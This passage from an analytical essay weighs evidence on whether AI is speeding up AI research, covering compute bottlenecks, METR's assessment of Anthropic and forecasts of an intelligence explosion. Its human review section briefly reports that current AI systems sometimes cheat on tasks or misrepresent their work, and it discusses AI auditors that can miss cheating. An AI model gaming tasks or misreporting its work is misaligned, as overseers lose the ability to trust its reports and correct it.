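But a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for each task. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces Kwa's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research to about 2.1-fold. People also write code of little value because it now takes less effort or because they enjoy it. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought the increase in useful code might be only about 2.5-fold, which would give 1.6 times as much research. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5 times, but he says others at METR disagree with him.

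AI progress speeds up by even less, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress might be proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If so, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast with the same chips make progress only 1.8 times as fast. Eight times as much code would then mean less than twice the rate of progress, even if every extra line were as useful as the old ones.

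### What AI companies' spending suggests

Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ is exactly 1 for labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate the real value from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have bought much more of it per employee.

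The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, is 2.58. At that value, when the price of computing power halves relative to wages, a company buys about six times as much of it per employee.

But companies that train larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power was getting cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as we would expect if researchers are of little use without experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing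 without extra experiments.

Under the first result, AI labour can replace computing power, so software alone could produce an explosion if the returns to research are high enough. Under the second, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research proceeds. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

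Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That puts the ratio of experiments to final training at nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the results, because the method depends on changes over time, but the ratio may well have changed.

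The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It falls to 1.49 for the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if the price of computing power is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. That might not matter in practice for a long time, because with the equal weights used in the table, a σ of 0.89 would still let unlimited labour multiply research output about 300-fold.

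A company could get much better evidence by giving its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour for this, because hiring extra people for an experiment is expensive.

### Experiments near full scale

A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers need to know what works at full size. More efficient software doesn't solve this problem by itself because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training by the same proportion. A company can then train a more powerful model with the same compute, but it can't run any more experiments at that model's scale than it could at the old one's.

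The best reply is that researchers can learn to predict large results from small ones. If they could do this reliably with models a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment takes. They already make some such predictions, and AI might improve them. But one improvement would raise the limit only once. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from ever smaller experiments.

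AI might also waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts choose them. On eight AI research problems, a model or an expert decided what to try, and the same separate AI system wrote the code for all of them. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt was the standard for comparison.

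The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

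This is direct evidence that good judgement can replace some computing power. It is weak evidence about the largest experiments, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and all of them fit on a single chip.

Even good experiments might lead to methods that need more chips than the company has. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms probably don't have such a sharp limit.

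### The length of training runs

Training a leading model takes about three months. If each generation takes at least that long, a company can train at most four a year. More chips don't fully solve this, because researchers can run more experiments at once but still have to wait for the results.

Davidson and colleagues think that training times and limited computing power make a takeoff within hours or days very unlikely. They say that in one model, takeoff takes months even under very aggressive assumptions.

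Developers can get around the delay by improving a model after its main training, for example by giving it better tools or more practice. They can make and test some of these changes within a day. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected improvements of this kind were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computing. Like Ord, they expect these quick gains to run out eventually.

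More efficient training can also shorten the training run. After a tenfold improvement, a company could train an equally good model in nine days instead of 90, or spend the full 90 days on a much better one. It can't do both, so shortening each generation means a smaller gain per generation.

### Human review

People still check much of what AI systems do, with good reason. According to Chan and colleagues, today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete.

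The amount of checking people do may matter less than the delay it causes. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour could raise research output more than 100,000-fold if people had to do only 1 percent of the tasks. But if a safety review of each new model took a month, the company could produce at most twelve generations a year, however many reviewers it hired.

AI can do some of the checking. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating in every run of their experiment, and they personally checked only the submissions it flagged. That saves a lot of time, but nobody looks at the cases the auditor misses. Chan and colleagues say that using AI systems reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem.

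Unlike a shortage of chips, human review slows the loop only while someone requires it. A company afraid of losing its lead could cut back on review. A government could instead require independent evaluators to examine a model before the company uses it for research, a measure Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider.

### Feedback from the physical world

An AI can test a change to a training program entirely inside a data centre. Biology experiments and much of the work needed to make better chips are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. These limits may matter more for what a superintelligence could achieve than for whether better software leads to one.

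The futurist Anders Sandberg listed things that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself: slow experiments, economic growth, investment, software complexity, available hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that none of these is likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but think a cleverer experimenter could often get the same information another way. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might learn what it needs from a set of tiny experiments. They also argue that research today is short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also reached their maximum speed. With more scientists, they think, some would surely find faster methods.

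Experiments could probably go faster, but that doesn't establish how much faster. We should also expect a well-run laboratory to be short of both scientists and equipment, because it spends money on each until another dollar would help equally on either.

Loosemore and Goertzel were right about investment. They acknowledged that funding was weak in 2011 but expected it to increase greatly once the technology looked close. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies now spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

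They were more cautious about hardware. If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of copies in a couple of years, but probably not a million, so the intelligence explosion would start slowly. This problem mostly doesn't apply to today's models, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

Loosemore and Goertzel say neurons are so slow that a machine with a similar design to the brain could run about a thousand times as fast before bandwidth or the speed of light became a serious problem. They also say the AI could develop faster hardware instead if its software proved too complicated to improve. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about complexity, but developing hardware may take years, while improving software takes months.

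### Better chips and more factories

Davidson and colleagues divide AI's improvement of AI into three feedback loops, each of which relieves a different shortage. They estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits, though they call the numbers very rough.

| Loop | What AI does | Shortage it relieves | Main delay | Possible increase in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
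| Software | Replaces researchers at AI companies | Human researchers | Months to train a model | At least a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Replaces researchers at chip companies | Computing power from existing factories | Months to change production and make enough new chips | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs factories, using robots | Factories and the workers to run them | Years to build a factory | About 100,000-fold |

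The software loop will probably start first, because AI companies have detailed records of their own work and can test most changes on a computer. The loop makes better use of existing chips but can't supply new ones, so it may slow down if research needs more full-scale experiments, even with plenty of AI researchers.

The chip technology loop would then provide more computing power without new factories. AI would take over the research done at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). Much of this work depends on specialised knowledge that experienced researchers pass on in person, so AI has less written material to learn from. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but at the recent rate of growth, they would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

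To remove the shortage of factories, AI and robots would have to take over everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished plant. Davidson and colleagues expect this to happen last, but they don't think it must always take years. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain, which is a small computer, so physics allows computing power to multiply very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run whatever software people choose, so the example doesn't show that anyone can multiply general-purpose chips that quickly.

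In one scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows. Progress speeds up again only later, as AI improves chips and robots build factories. In another, software and chip technology are both too weak to sustain acceleration, so growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots take over production.

The slower loops also give more people a chance to intervene. Chip technology depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and new data centres need land and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

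## What the record inside AI companies shows so far

Most AI research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders usually have to judge its pace from the models those companies release. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

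### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and records of how much code people had written and how much the company spent running AI agents. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring how AI speeds up research. The company turned down a few requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, as thezvi notes in a commentary that quotes METR at length.

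METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic invited the assessment while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, but not that the speed-up is dangerous, so it is hard to say which conclusion would serve its interests.

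The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI fits to many benchmark results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval accounts for chance variation in the scores, but the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Given this spread, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

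The figure for all companies may be lower than Anthropic's partly because Anthropic started unusually slowly. METR lists this as a reason it might be overstating the acceleration. For example, if Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, their progress has accelerated 1.9-fold. But if a typical company was already gaining 13.5 points a year, Anthropic's current pace is only 1.4 times that, and some of its apparent acceleration is catching up.

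The AECI also consists of tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on work that is harder to define could be slower. But METR also sees reasons why progress could be underestimated. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's unofficial German translation of the assessment's opening pages, includes two: some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

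### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If Anthropic kept adding chips at the old rate, those chips would still account for much of its progress, but not for the speedup.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

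Staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to a statement by McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR says the company then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second concern is serious, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal.

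We can learn a little about the hidden evidence from how the people who saw it reacted. METR argues that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that some other input would have to grow remarkably. Its team had not expected to find one, according to thezvi, but most of the staff on the project came to believe in it. So the hidden evidence probably supports the headline figure, or at least doesn't contradict it. However, METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff still disagree about it.

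### Why the public record looks steadier

Epoch AI's public index has risen at a roughly steady rate over the same period. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably say that progress jumped when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model but has otherwise continued as before.

This is partly because Anthropic's best models are not public. METR's data included three unreleased models from the past six months, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August to September, and the third in September to October. That is much faster than one model every three months, but the training runs may have overlapped or built on one another, so the dates don't show how long a full generation takes.

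A delay before release hides only part of a speedup inside a company. Suppose the pace inside a company doubles from 10 to 20 points a year, and the public sees each model three months late. In the first year, the company's internal models gain 20 points and its public ones gain 17.5. Anthropic's estimates are consistent with this. The documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

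The rest of the difference probably arises because one measure tracks a single company, while the other tracks the best public score, whichever company holds it. If a company that was behind doubles its pace and catches up with the leader, its trend becomes much steeper while the best score hardly changes. The two findings are therefore compatible, but METR has good evidence only that one company sped up, and much weaker evidence that the whole field did.

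Anthropic's statements were more cautious than METR's. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the August report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

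Anthropic and METR may both be right on the narrow point. If overall progress sped up by a factor of about 1.9 and AI was responsible for four fifths of the increase, AI's own contribution was a factor of about 1.7. But a reader of the public report would naturally have assumed a figure well below 2. According to Boston 25 News, METR says that report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, which seems a fair criticism.

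The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later assessment and thought that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace and of where it stands under the policy.

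### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

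Under Greenblatt's rough formula, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55. If that labour really had become 12 times as productive, the same chips would have produced almost four times the progress. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI requires researchers to be only about 2.6 times as productive. This is close to the central estimate of 2.5 in Kwa (2026), which is based on how much code Anthropic's staff produced in the spring. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations are rough and they describe different months.

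People often treat speed and value as the same thing when they estimate how much AI helps them work. An analyst who goes from making one chart a day to three is three times as fast, but if only the first chart affects any decision, the work is worth hardly more than before. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. Looking back, participants put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025, compared with 2-fold for March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5-fold by March 2027.

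Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a more careful reading of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported earlier in 2026. On this reading, the company would be indifferent between its AI tools and a world without them in which every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. The speedup would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely.

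Staff surveys have also misled in the opposite direction. In February 2026 Anthropic cited one as evidence that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were crude, and the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. The survey also tested for full automation, so it could have missed a large speed-up that came well before AI replaced anyone.

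### Measuring automation directly

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads, with people supervising. The estimate rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

This is a striking change, but the index has weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. AI's share can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose a company's staff lead 100 projects, and Claude then starts 35 small ones that nobody would have done otherwise. Claude now leads 26 percent of the projects, though people still lead 100. If the extra projects matter less, AI's share of the progress is well below 26 percent.

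Extrapolating from two points is also risky. If the February figure was 1 percent and the share keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 50 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent about a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, it could be above 90 percent by February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The last part of the work could take much longer if it consists of the decisions that are hardest for AI.

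OpenAI measures the tasks its agents complete. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express.

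If a success rate includes projects that people had to rescue, it is weak evidence of what AI could do unattended, but it may still be a good guide to how much time AI saves. If a researcher spends one hour helping an agent through a job that used to take eight, the researcher saves seven hours even though the agent could not do the job alone. AI could therefore double a company's pace while failing most tests of autonomy.

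### Evidence against a strong loop

In a September 2026 essay, Naam asks why an intelligence explosion, if one has begun, is so hard to see. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models kept improving on benchmarks. This kind of evidence is important because the tasks come from the company's own work, not from a test that developers have had time to prepare for. The results would be stronger evidence against an explosion if they came from several companies and from the newest internal models.

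METR's assessment, which appeared two months later, weakens any argument that nothing has changed. It weakens Naam's calculation that the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself less, because one doubling needn't lead to another. Computers cut laboratory calculations from weeks to minutes, for instance, but science didn't keep speeding up as a result.

AI agents also did poorly at writing research papers in a July 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers who did the original work rejected the agents' papers. This shows that the agents couldn't yet do the whole job to a professional standard, but not how much they would have helped those researchers, who could have corrected a bad idea on the first day. The result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about relying on AI more to assist them than to work autonomously. It supports Patel's critics more than it supports anyone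 who denies that AI is speeding up research at all.

Both pieces of evidence are old for a field in which Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. Newer models may no longer have the problem, but believers in a fast takeoff need to repeat the tests to show that.

### A faster pace or a self-sustaining loop

A year of rapid progress could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a smaller change that is already over. Suppose again that a company's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 20 points in the following year. Here are three ways this could have happened.

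| Pattern | Points gained in each quarter | Total for the year | Total for the next year if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump, then the old pace | 2.5, 12.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 20 | 10 |
| The pace doubles once | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 20 |
| The pace keeps rising | 3, 4, 5.5, 7.5 | 20 | Almost 70 |

The newer unreleased models make it less likely that progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at its ordinary rate, because they stayed above the line that pattern predicts. The released models alone could fit that pattern.

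Telling a pace that doubled once from one that keeps rising is much harder. Successive published estimates give a hint of a continuing rise. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, the Haiku documentation gave 1.7, and METR gave 1.9. If the pace had doubled once in October 2025, newer models should not, on average, have changed the estimate. But the confidence interval for METR's figure covers all three, so the increase could easily be noise or a result of small changes in method. The second and third patterns in the table also differ by only a few points in any quarter, and a single model can easily score that far above or below the trend.

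The pace could keep rising because the company hires more people, buys more chips and spends more on running AI agents every quarter, so a rising pace alone would not prove that the loop sustains itself. In a self-sustaining loop, better AI would keep the pace rising without those additions. One estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, puts the threshold for such a loop at about 15 percent more research effort per index point, but METR's public figures can't show whether Anthropic has reached it.

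METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic has never tried to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and staff. A company could test this on a small scale by keeping the staff and computing budget of a few research teams fixed for a year, replacing their AI model every few months, and measuring whether they found improvements faster with each new model than with the one before. The test would leave out the largest training runs, where compute shortages are most likely to matter, but it would separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more money.

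METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Lorica considers this one reason the findings are significant. But it does not support strong conclusions, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived, METR says it isn't confident in its current view, and readers can't examine the analysis. The finding also fits a steady doubled pace, with no feedback loop speeding up progress further, as well as it fits a fast takeoff.

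The data support a real speed-up at Anthropic, somewhere between modest and threefold and mostly due to AI. They slightly support the idea that the pace is still rising. They don't yet show whether the speed-up comes from a self-sustaining loop or from the company using better tools and spending more every month.

### How forecasters responded

Many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR published its estimate of a speed-up near 2 times, by amounts that depended on what they had expected. The blogger thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so the estimate was a large surprise for him. The blogger made only minor changes to his own forecast because he had already taken the companies' warnings at face value. He places the measured acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research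 in 2027.

This evidence justifies forecasting earlier dates, but how much earlier depends on whether the forecaster thinks the pace of progress has doubled once or will keep doubling. Suppose that in late 2026 a milestone is six years away at the old pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the milestone arrives in three years, in late 2029. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year and four times in the second, it arrives in two years, in late 2028. Further acceleration therefore brings the date forward by only one year, compared with three from the first doubling. It matters much more for a milestone 30 years away at the old pace, which would take 15 years after a single doubling but only four if the pace doubled every year.

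The METR figures should therefore change near-term forecasts quite a lot, even for people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of very distant capabilities, such as AI far beyond the best humans in every field, depend much more on whether the acceleration continues. One year of data from one company is little evidence either way. When several forecasters revise their dates after reading the same redacted report, their revisions are not independent opinions.
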